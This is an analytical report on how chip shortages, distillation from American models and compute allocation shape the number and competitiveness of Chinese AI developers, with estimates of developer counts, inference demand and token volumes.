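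Anthropic's account supports the general charge against Moonshot better than it supports Kratsios's specific one. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers, but it mainly discussed Claude Opus, a less capable model than Fable. Only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and in that case Z.ai made the attempt and gave up. Kratsios may have had other evidence.

The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how many examples a company used for training. Anthropic said that Z.ai had used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. If that is true, American data centres were doing some of the computing for these companies' users.

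Even so, the volume would be more than enough for distillation. Ho estimated that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its share, about 13 million, of the exchanges reported in February. If Alibaba's exchanges were equally long, they came to about 1.2 trillion tokens. Alibaba could have discarded 99 per cent of those tokens and still had three times as much text as it takes to distil R1.

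It is much harder to find out how much the models improved. Anthropic said that Alibaba had used the material for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but nobody outside Alibaba can compare these models with versions trained without the material. In its experiments, Anthropic found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than it had detected. Since Anthropic competes with these companies, its view of how much distillation helped them needs independent support.

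Ryan Fedasiuk thinks many officials overestimate how much distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) contributes to Chinese AI progress. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he argued that DeepSeek-R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he credited Moonshot with inventing its own way of having many AI agents work together. He thinks stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it, though he also wants Washington to punish companies that obtain American models' outputs by fraud.

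Ho's estimate gives a rough idea of how large the slowdown might be. Suppose distillation saves a Chinese developer a factor of three in effective compute, and effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year. Losing that saving would set the developer back by

ln 3 / ln 12 ≈ 0.44 years,

or a little over five months. A lag of four to seven months would become one of nine to twelve. This may be too high for flagship models, because much of Ho's evidence comes from students far smaller than their teachers, while the largest Chinese models have trillions of parameters. Anthropic predicted in May that the American lead could reach 12 to 24 months, but only if the United States also closed the gaps in its export controls.

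### Whether many developers are also independent

In the example of the ten companies, sharing reduced the compute needed for experiments from 90 units to nine. The country still had ten developers, but only as much experimental research as one would have done alone. Customers would benefit from ten companies competing on price and service, but none of the ten would find a promising idea that the shared experiments left out.

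One way to judge a developer's independence is to ask whether it could keep improving its models if its rivals stopped publishing and it lost access to the models whose outputs it trains on. Counts of models reveal little about this. Luong, using Epoch AI's data, found that the number of open Chinese models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. The Chinese government gave a figure of 1,509 in July 2025. Luong notes that some counts include adapted versions of existing models, which can greatly inflate the total.

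The leading Chinese developers are more independent than they are in the model of perfect sharing. For instance, Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, while MiniMax, Alibaba and later Moonshot turned to linear attention, which relies on fixed-size summaries of earlier text. These companies use one another's results, but they also run experiments whose results the others do not have.

Several Chinese developers may rely on the same few American models to train their own. If Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best models to selected customers, these developers would all lose access at about the same time. The number of Chinese developers might not fall at first, but their models would probably all drop further behind.

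American developers borrow from Chinese ones too. Meta's researchers used GRPO, DeepSeek's form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, as a starting point for their Code World Model. According to Hugging Face, Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, said that GRPO had sped up reinforcement learning research at most American laboratories. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Borrowing therefore doesn't prove that a company can't do its own research.

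But an American leader could more easily replace the methods it borrows. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, OpenAI would have to find more of its methods itself, and it has the chips to run the experiments. Z.ai spends less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on research compute. A company of that size might have to give up a whole line of research if a rival stopped publishing.

Some Chinese companies may already be publishing less. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories, which it did not name, seemed to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. In April Epoch AI had reported signs that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases. Alibaba's choice affects many other developers, who have made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen series.

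Some developers have moved towards open publication or continued it. Baidu, which had favoured closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek's example. Moonshot still published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

A young company has good reasons to publish its models, because a popular open model attracts staff, investors and customers. Once the company is well known, it gains less from the attention and may lose customers to other companies that charge less to run the same model. Several Chinese developers have now reached that stage.

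If open releases stopped, companies that depend on them would survive, since they could keep using the models they had already downloaded. But to keep up with the frontier, each company would have to pretrain its own models and run more of its own experiments, with whatever chips it could get.

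## How many frontier developers a national stock of compute can support

A company that does its own pretraining and experiments needs some minimum amount of compute. In a country with a fixed stock of chips, that minimum limits how many such companies can operate at once:

number of developers ≤ (national compute × share used to develop models) ÷ compute needed per developer

Suppose Chinese companies have about 2 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2026 and use all of them to build and run their own models. China can then support one frontier developer if each needs 1.8 million, five if each needs 350,000, and 57 if each needs 35,000.

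The 2 million figure may be too high. ChinaTalk's estimate from earlier in the year was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 million B300-equivalents. Model developers also don't get the whole stock, because companies use some of the chips for other things, such as choosing which videos and ads to show people.

| Compute needed per developer, in B300-equivalents | Developers get all of 2 million | Developers get half of 2 million | Developers get all of 1.1 million |
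|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 350,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 35,000 | 57 | 28 | 32 |

The estimated number of frontier developers changes by a factor of about fifty depending on how much compute a company needs to count as one, while uncertainty about the size of the national compute stock changes it by a factor of about two.

The formula works only if the national stock and the developer's needs count the same uses of compute. The 1.8 million covers everything a large developer does, including serving users. If serving takes half of that, the developer needs 900,000 for research and training. If serving also takes half of China's stock, 1 million remains for research and training, and the answer is still one developer. Subtracting serving from the national stock but not from the developer's needs would halve the answer.

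### What a developer needs

The highest of the three entry levels is close to what a leading American developer would have at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used a year earlier. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval | In B300-equivalents |
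|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 630,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 480,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 400,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 250,000 |

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In May, Josh You wrote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic implied roughly another fourfold increase in 2026. Anthropic would then end the year with about 1.9 million B300-equivalents and OpenAI with 2.8 million, which is more than the whole Chinese stock in the example.

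Near-frontier developers need far less compute. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments and serving users, and the final training run uses little of it at this level. With 35,000 B300s running at 35 per cent of their rated performance, Moonshot could have repeated the final run for Kimi K2.5 in about 29 hours.

Z.ai's accounts allow a rough estimate of the total. The company spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that paid for 8,000 to 16,000 H100-class chips running all year, or about 3,300 to 6,600 B300-equivalents. To keep its place behind the leaders, a company has to add compute about as fast as they do. Two years of threefold annual growth would give Z.ai 30,000 to 59,000 B300-equivalents by the end of 2026, and fourfold growth would give it 53,000 to 105,000.

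These figures cover only research. If the company used the same number of chips to serve users, it would need between 59,000 and 210,000 in total. China's 2 million chips could then support between nine and 33 companies like Z.ai, or between four and 16 if half the stock went to other purposes. The estimate extrapolates from one company's spending, and nobody outside Z.ai knows whether its compute grew that fast. But it suggests that 35,000 chips is too low an entry level for a company that both does research and serves many users, and that "more than fifty" companies is too optimistic.

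### When the entry level rises faster than the stock

The number of developers a country can support falls whenever the compute each one needs grows faster than the national stock. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and the entry level by a factor of h, then after t years the number is

N(t) = N(0) × (g/h)^t.

OpenAI's record suggests that h is about 4. For g, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 3.3, the yearly growth factor of the world's AI compute since 2022. More recent data point to slower growth. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total stock will slow towards the same rate. China's stock may be growing even more slowly, since the share of the world's chips that Chinese companies own has been falling.

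| Yearly growth of the stock | 35,000 needed now: after two years | After four years | 350,000 needed now: after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 38 | 26 | 3 | 2 |
| 3-fold | 32 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.5-fold | 22 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2-fold | 14 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The table starts from 57 and five developers and assumes that the entry level quadruples every year. The number of developers then halves about every two and a half years if the stock triples annually, or every year if the stock only doubles. China could therefore have several times as many chips in 2030 as it has now and still support fewer companies near the frontier.

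The entry level may not keep quadrupling, though. OpenAI expected its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Chips also do more computation per watt each year, so its compute might grow about 3.3-fold. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has grown at about the same rate since August 2024, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If the entry level and the stock both grow at that rate, the number of developers the stock can support stays the same.

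The leaders also cannot outgrow the world's chip production for ever. In a May article, Epoch AI considered a scenario in which Anthropic and OpenAI together started with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their own each year while the world's total tripled. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total. Industry spending on chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and it would have to more than double annually to sustain fourfold growth. The pressure on smaller developers could therefore last for several years, but it would ease once the leaders had taken most of the supply.

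### Counting the developers

By some counts, China has far more developers than the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names three companies competing at the American frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and contrasts them with dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models. Gul sees having so many companies as partly a strength, because China stays in the race even if one or two of them fail badly.

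The comparison uses a higher standard for American companies than for Chinese ones. Gul also mentions xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as American model makers, which brings the American total to seven. On the Chinese side, Gul names 15 companies with their own models:

- DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan, which are known mainly for their models
- Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and Meituan, which are large companies with other main businesses
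- iFlytek and SenseTime, which were working on speech and image recognition long before chatbots.

Gul's evidence of quality also includes products other than general language models, such as ByteDance's video generator Seedance. Gul points out that Xiaomi and Meituan did very well on OpenRouter, but popularity there partly reflects price, and Chinese developers compete hard on price.

Stanford's AI Index gives a more even comparison. It uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes models that advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or were widely cited. In 2025 American organisations produced 50 of them, Chinese organisations 30 and South Korean ones five. Of the 20 organisations that produced the most that year, eight were Chinese companies and six were American.

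| Chinese companies | Notable models, 2025 | American companies | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 11 | OpenAI | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | Google | 12 |
| ByteDance | 3 | Anthropic | 7 |
| Moonshot | 3 | xAI | 5 |
| Z.ai | 3 | Meta | 3 |
| MiniMax | 2 | Nvidia | 2 |
| Ant Group | 1 | | |
| Baidu | 1 | | |

Alibaba accounts for 37 per cent of the Chinese models, almost the same as OpenAI's share of the American ones. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, and the AI Index warns that the list is not a census. Epoch AI says in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that its researchers know the American industry better. That remark concerns its compute estimates, but the same gap could make the list miss some Chinese companies.

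Which of the two countries has more frontier developers therefore depends on the standard used. By Gul's count, the United States has three companies at the frontier and China has none, because every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. By a lower standard, China has more companies, eight to six in the AI Index and 15 to seven among the companies Gul names. The Chinese figures roughly match the formula, which predicts that a stock of 2 million B300-equivalents can support at most one company on the scale of Anthropic but many on the scale of Z.ai.

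Companies were still entering the Chinese field in 2026, including the games company miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares the arrival of these three to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build language models from scratch. According to Gul, Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, so a company can now enter without any American hardware.

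The newcomers' models are also large. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported in June that Xiaomi, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all released models with more than a trillion parameters. Those counts overstate the compute the models use if few of the parameters are active at once.

Some companies have also left. The best-known is 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, which stopped training very large models in early 2025. Lee said only the biggest technology companies could afford to continue. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine the same year and is often listed with 01.AI among the companies that gave up, but Gul still includes it among those that maintain their own models.

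Lee's reason is lack of money, but a shortage of chips could still be the underlying cause, because a shortage makes compute more expensive. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, tentatively estimated in *Why America Wins* that Chinese companies paid around 60 per cent more for compute than they would have without American restrictions. A company that could afford to train large models at the lower price might have to stop at the higher one, and it could truthfully give lack of money as the reason.

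A minimum scale should drive out small companies first, but the entries and exits only partly fit this pattern. The newcomers are large companies with income from other businesses, and 01.AI, which dropped out, was a start-up. But Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax also began as start-ups and have stayed near the frontier.

### Whether scarcity concentrates compute

If each developer needs a large minimum amount of compute, a country with few chips should have a small number of developers that hold most of them. But Pilz and Khan's estimates for the end of 2026 show a lower share going to the largest developers in China than in the United States. On rounded figures, the five largest Chinese developers use about 32 per cent of the compute available to Chinese companies, and the five largest American developers use about 42 per cent of the American total.

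Their ratios of 8.1 to 1 for the two countries and 10 to 1 for the average top-five developer give a similar result. The American top five must therefore have a larger share of their country's compute, by a factor of

10 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 1.2.

If the American share is 42 per cent, the Chinese share comes to 34 per cent, close to the 32 per cent from the rounded figures.

The American figure agrees with separate estimates for the end of 2025. The five developers in Epoch AI's table together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the five American companies with the most AI chips owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. The five developers therefore used the equivalent of 43 per cent of that amount. Their share of all American compute would be a little lower, because other American companies own chips too.

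The top five developers seem to have a smaller share of the national stock in China, where compute is scarce, than in the United States. The evidence is weak, however, because Pilz and Khan's 80 per cent interval for the ratio of the American top five's compute to the Chinese top five's runs from 6 to 18. At 6, the Chinese top five's share would be about a third larger than the American top five's, and at 18 it would be less than half as large.

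Compute is also very unevenly divided among China's top five developers. ByteDance has about half of their compute, or around 16 per cent of the national total. With a national stock of 2 million B300-equivalents, that is about 320,000, and the other four average about 80,000 each. In the United States, OpenAI had 28 per cent of the compute of the five developers in Epoch AI's table. If that share still roughly holds, it has about 12 per cent of the American total. China's largest developer may therefore have a bigger share of its country's compute than the largest American developer has, even though China's top five together have a smaller share than the American five.

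ByteDance's size could be an effect of scarcity, since a rich company can outbid others for rented chips and find ways to use data centres abroad. But it also runs some of the world's most popular apps, so it would need many chips even without a shortage.

If the four developers behind it stay within months of the frontier with an average of 80,000 B300-equivalents each, the minimum for a near-frontier developer is below 350,000. That average falls within the range of 59,000 to 210,000 calculated from Z.ai's spending.

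The top five leave about 1.36 million B300-equivalents to everyone else in China. That would be enough for 17 more developers with 80,000 each, but smaller model makers, cloud customers and companies running recommendation systems already use many of these chips. So a Chinese company that wants to enter is competing with those users for chips at least as much as with ByteDance.

Concentration has been increasing in the United States, where compute is more plentiful. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They rent much of it to others, so this doesn't directly show concentration among developers. But OpenAI's share of the world's operating AI compute also rose in 2025, to between 10 and 15 per cent. Evidently, a few companies can gather a large share of chips even without a shortage.

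### Why the United States has few frontier developers too

With 8.1 times China's stock of compute, American companies would have about 16 million B300-equivalents, enough for nine developers with 1.8 million each, but Gul counts only three at the frontier. This is an objection to any argument that compute determines the number of developers. Extra chips might not give China many more developers either.

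At least two American companies, Meta and SpaceXAI, fell behind despite having enough compute to compete. At the end of 2025 Meta's AI laboratory had about 1 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic had 1.2 million, though both figures are uncertain enough that Meta may have had more. Gul nevertheless places Anthropic at the frontier and Meta outside it. SpaceXAI had 600,000, then agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site. A company that leases out a large part of its compute is not short of it, so something else must have held SpaceXAI back, perhaps weaker models or too few customers.

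These cases show that compute alone is not enough for a company to reach the frontier. It may still be necessary, and the formula gives only an upper limit. Chinese companies with good researchers and many customers could still lack chips, even if American companies lack good researchers or paying customers instead.

The entry level also depends more on the American stock of compute than on the Chinese one. American leaders buy or rent as much compute as they can afford and find, and their size sets the amount needed to compete at the frontier. If the American stock doubled, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably take a large part of the increase, the entry level would rise, and the number of American frontier developers might not change. Chinese companies have little influence on that level. When American leaders double their compute, a given Chinese stock can support half as many companies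 of that size.

This makes the American count a poor guide to what China would do with more chips, but it does suggest that new companies would not get all of them. ByteDance, like the American leaders, would probably use many of the extra chips to grow. More compute might give China its first one or two frontier developers without increasing the total number of developers.

Compute isn't really abundant in the United States either. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent in 2026, and suggested that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. Small American developers have to pay the higher price too.

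### Pooling compute in one project

China could try to overcome its shortage at the frontier by combining the chips of many companies. The AI Futures Project argues that what matters is how much compute a country concentrates in a single project. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. But the American chips were spread across companies and other users. Google had about 15 per cent of the world total and OpenAI between 5 and 10 per cent, while China's DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent.

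In the group's scenario, China begins to gather its compute in 2026 and puts 10 per cent of the world total into one national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent. The United States has five times as much compute as China overall, but its leading project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

The same plan can be worked out with the figures for late 2026. A project with two thirds of China's compute would have 1.33 million B300-equivalents, against 1.8 million for a large American developer. ByteDance alone has about 320,000. Assuming equal efficiency and effective compute that grows twelvefold a year, the shortage of compute puts ByteDance

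ln(1.8 ÷ 0.32) ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.7 years

behind, or a little over eight months. The pooled project would be only about six weeks behind. Pooling would therefore shorten the lag by about seven months. It would shorten the lag behind OpenAI by the same amount, but if OpenAI reaches 2.8 million, the pooled project would still be about four months behind it.

The national project would leave other developers with 670,000 B300-equivalents between them. That is enough for eight companies instead of 25, at 80,000 each, even if nobody else used any of the remaining chips. The project would also compete with users for the same hardware. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for running models as China.

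A government would also find it difficult to gather two thirds of the compute that Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk estimates that 36 per cent of it is in other countries, so the project would need slightly more than all the chips inside China provide. It would have to take nearly every one of those chips, including the ones now used for video recommendations and chatbots, or depend on data centres that foreign governments could close to it. Many of the domestic chips are also of different makes and in different places. Combining them in one training run would be hard, though the project could use them separately for experiments.

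Chinese companies had shown little sign of pooling compute on this scale by the end of 2026. ByteDance's share of Chinese compute was about a quarter of the share the plan requires, and Gul said Chinese companies competed with one another as fiercely as with foreign ones. Even without a national project, Chinese models had reached roughly the lag that the AI Futures Project expected, at least on public benchmarks. The scenario may have underestimated how much efficiency, distillation and published research could help companies working separately.

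Pooling compute also commits it to one set of research choices. A single project would avoid repeating experiments across a dozen companies, but its managers would decide which ideas to test at full scale. If they made a serious mistake, no other Chinese company would have enough compute to show that a different approach worked better. Separate companies can each test less, but if one makes a mistake, the others can continue. Gul's argument for a dispersed industry is strongest on this point, though it depends on each company having enough compute to pursue its own ideas.

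## Serving users with few chips

A developer does the final training run for a model once, but every answer the finished model gives takes more computation. If ten times as many people use the model, or the same people give it ten times as much text, inference takes about ten times as much compute, while the compute used for training stays the same. A shortage that hardly affects the training of a flagship model can therefore limit how many people get to use it.

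### How much computation an answer takes

To process one token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per active parameter. Training takes about six, because the developer also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Inference has therefore used as much computation as the final training run once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point after processing about 44 trillion. Li (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, reported that ByteDance's Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June. At that rate, a service would process 44 trillion tokens in about six hours.

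Suppose the small developer with 35,000 B300-equivalents serves a model with 40 billion active parameters. Each token takes 80 billion operations. If the chips achieve 10 per cent of their rated performance, they process

35,000 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.10 × 86,400 ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

tokens a day, or about 17 trillion. The same chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about 17 hours, whereas serving users at this rate takes all of them every day.

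The 10 per cent is much lower than the 35 per cent assumed for training, mainly because memory speed limits how fast a model can generate text. A B300 reads about 8 terabytes a second and, at one byte per parameter, can generate at most 200 tokens a second for a single user. That uses less than half a per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

Writing for many users at once helps, but the chip also has to read a separate cache for each user's text. If each cache is 2 gigabytes, the caches of 20 users take as long to read as the 40 gigabytes of parameters. With 20 users, the chip writes 2,000 tokens a second in total and uses under 4 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. With caches of that size, it uses less than about 7 per cent no matter how many users the developer adds. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens also go to different experts, so the chips have to read far more than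 40 gigabytes of parameters.

Reading a question is more efficient than writing an answer, so 10 per cent is a plausible average for the two together. It could easily be half or double that, which would give between 8.5 and 34 trillion tokens a day. Smaller caches and better scheduling raise the average. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* cites state television figures that Mooncake, which uses separate chips for reading and writing, lets the same hardware handle 75 per cent more requests. For the developer with 35,000 chips, that is equivalent to having about 26,000 more.

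How many users 17 trillion tokens a day can serve depends on what they do. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions might use 20,000 tokens a day, including earlier messages that the model processes again. At that rate, 17 trillion tokens would serve 850 million people. China had just over 700 million users of generative AI in the first half of 2026, according to ITHome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026). An agent, a program that completes a task by calling the model over and over, might use 20 million tokens a day, so the same chips would support only 850,000 agents. A shortage therefore limits how much work agents can do long before it limits how many people can chat, though the exact numbers depend on these rates of use, which are invented.

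### How many tokens China processes

The National Data Administration, China's data regulator, reported that the country used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 100 billion at the start of 2024 (Zhu, *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*). ByteDance's models accounted for more than 120 trillion of the daily total if the two figures in CGTN (2026) are comparable.

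ITHome gives a national total for June of more than 175 trillion tokens, from CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives more than 500 trillion for the same month. The last column below shows how many chips each total would require under the example's assumptions.

| Month in 2026 | Reported by | Tokens per day | B300-equivalents needed |
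|---|---|---|---|
| March | National Data Administration, for China | 140 trillion | 290,000 |
| March | ByteDance, for its own models | 120 trillion | 250,000 |
| June | CCID, for China | 175 trillion | 360,000 |
| June | State media, for China | 500 trillion | 1.03 million |
| June | ByteDance, for its own models | 180 trillion | 370,000 |

These figures are inconsistent. CCID's total for the whole country is no higher than ByteDance's figure for itself. The total of 500 trillion is 3.6 times the official total for March, but ByteDance's volume grew by only half. Everyone else's combined volume would have had to grow 16-fold in three months, from about 20 trillion to 320 trillion.

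More likely, the totals cover different things. For example, some may include only the tokens that companies sell, while others also include those they use in their own apps. According to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), customers of China's public clouds used 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, or about 5 trillion a day. That is a small part of the official national total for the end of 2025, even allowing for rapid growth.

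ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens would take 370,000 chips in the example, more than the 320,000 or so that the company might have for all its work at the end of 2026. Its average token must therefore need less computation than the example assumes. One reason may be that many tokens repeat text that the model has already read. An agent often sends its whole history with every step, and the developer can reuse the earlier calculations. ByteDance's prices for Doubao 2.1 Pro reflect this saving. It charges 6 yuan per million tokens read, but 1.2 yuan if the model has stored results for them. Tokens written cost 30 yuan per million.

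Token use has also grown much faster than hardware. ByteDance's token volume rose more than tenfold in the year to June. China's official AI computing capacity rose 2.8-fold over the same period, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Some of the difference must come from smaller models, better use of chips and repeated text, and some may come from chips that ByteDance rents abroad or has moved from other work.

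Comparisons of token totals between countries are even less reliable. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. ByteDance reported almost three times as many five months later, with far fewer chips. These totals show that people in China use AI heavily, but a shortage of chips could still limit what they can do with it.

Xinhua also reported that China's computing facilities were running at 71.4 per cent of capacity in June, despite the shortage. The figure covers computing facilities in general, and idle capacity in a remote data centre with old chips is of little use to a company that needs fast memory. Xinhua reported in December that Guangdong province and the city of Hefei had set up platforms to match buyers of tokens with sellers, so part of the problem is evidently that spare capacity is in the wrong place.

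### How serving users competes with research

Experiments get only the compute left over after final training runs and inference. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that OpenAI and other American companies put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research. At Alibaba, he said, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. The translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* has "most" instead of "the vast majority".

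When serving users takes a large share of compute, a small increase in demand can cause a large cut in the compute left for research. If serving users takes 80 of 100 units and demand rises by 10 per cent, it will take 88, and research will fall from 20 units to 12.

Lin's statement is the most direct evidence that serving users holds back research at a Chinese developer, but he gave no figures. By "delivery" he may also have meant more than answering users, since his team builds models for Alibaba's cloud customers. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, a range mostly above published estimates. But he also said that the enormous use of tokens for coding that American companies had described to him had not yet appeared in China. Chinese use has grown a great deal since then, so serving users probably holds back research more now, unless Alibaba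 has added chips just as fast.

The other speakers put less weight on chips. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, named chip production and software as China's main hardware problems, but he thought the small number of people willing to take big risks mattered more. He said Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. Yao blamed the business environment and culture for this, and if he is right, more chips would not be enough to change it. However, a shortage of chips could produce the same behaviour.

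Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, thought the gap with American models might be widening. He wanted developers to measure how much intelligence they gain per unit of investment and called scaling up "the dumbest way" to improve a model. He also hoped the government could help free people like Lin from delivery work. Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, expected China to do best in consumer products, because Chinese businesses are less willing to pay for software.

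Lin thought poor laboratories had some advantage because they have to design their algorithms and hardware systems together, while rich ones waste chips on training things that turn out to be useless. Even so, he gave a Chinese company only a 20 per cent chance of leading the world in three to five years, and he called that estimate very optimistic.

### Rationing in China and the United States

On 19 July 2026, a few days after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. The company said it would use all its available compute for existing subscribers and reopen gradually as it added capacity (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). According to the full notice, new customers would also have to buy the coding service separately from the chatbot, so that Moonshot could match its compute to demand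 more precisely (Yang, 2026, *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*). Selling the two separately makes sense if a few programmers with agents use as much compute as many chatbot users.

Other Chinese developers have rationed their services. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for access to its models for almost three weeks in February 2025, and it limited use of its chatbot in November 2026. Z.ai cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level in January 2026 and raised the price by at least 30 per cent the next month.

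Moonshot's suspension is weak evidence that Chinese developers are worse off than American ones, because any company can underestimate demand for a popular new product. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, linked the suspension to China's shortage of chips, but American companies have taken similar steps. OpenAI stopped selling new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for about a month in late 2023, and in March 2025 it limited image generation because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, its chips were "melting". Anthropic introduced weekly limits for subscribers in August 2025.

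A better test is how quickly a company can add chips once it runs short. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 120,000 B300s, while the four developers behind ByteDance in China's top five have an average of about 80,000 each. A Chinese start-up has no comparable seller. State television said in November that China could not fill its shortage of AI compute in the short term and would have to get more out of the chips it had. Wallstreetcn's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* reported that large Chinese internet companies were also signing long-term contracts to reserve compute. Those contracts leave less for small companies to rent when demand suddenly rises.

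Prices are harder to interpret, because a company can charge little during a shortage if its model needs less computation or if it is willing to lose money to gain customers. Z.ai's price increase is consistent with a shortage, but ByteDance says Doubao 2.1 Pro costs almost 80 per cent less to use than Anthropic's leading models.

### When other companies serve the model

Publishing a model's parameters lets other companies take over some of the work of serving it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each need the memory of at least ten Nvidia B300 chips, not counting caches. Few customers own such a system, so most pay a hosting company, which buys the chips and handles surges in demand. An American host can use Nvidia's newest chips without restriction, and its customers use none of Moonshot's compute.

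This helps less when demand is growing fastest. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before it published the parameters, so at first all the demand fell on its own chips. Publishing the parameters also does little for users in China. If a Chinese cloud company serves Kimi to Chinese customers, the work moves to another company but still uses the same national stock of chips.

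The most quoted evidence that Chinese models are popular comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Yang reported in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* that Chinese models processed more tokens there than American models in the first two weeks of March 2026. According to Xinhua, by 26 July they had led for 13 weeks in a row and held the top five places. That streak began in late April, so American models must have regained the lead for a while after mid-March.

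These rankings leave out most of the market, including people who use ChatGPT through its own app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter attracts programmers who like to switch between models, and a cheap model will attract those who use the most tokens. If a Chinese model costs a fifth as much per token as an American one, it earns a fifth of the revenue for the same number of tokens. The rankings also classify models by developer, so DeepSeek counts as Chinese even when it runs on American chips in Texas.

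Whether such use counts as Chinese deployment depends on the question being asked. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes China as seeking influence over standards and geopolitical leverage by supplying AI to much of the developing world. Whose chips run the models may not matter much for that purpose. But Heim's claim is about how many users a country can serve, and chips in Texas do not add to China's capacity.

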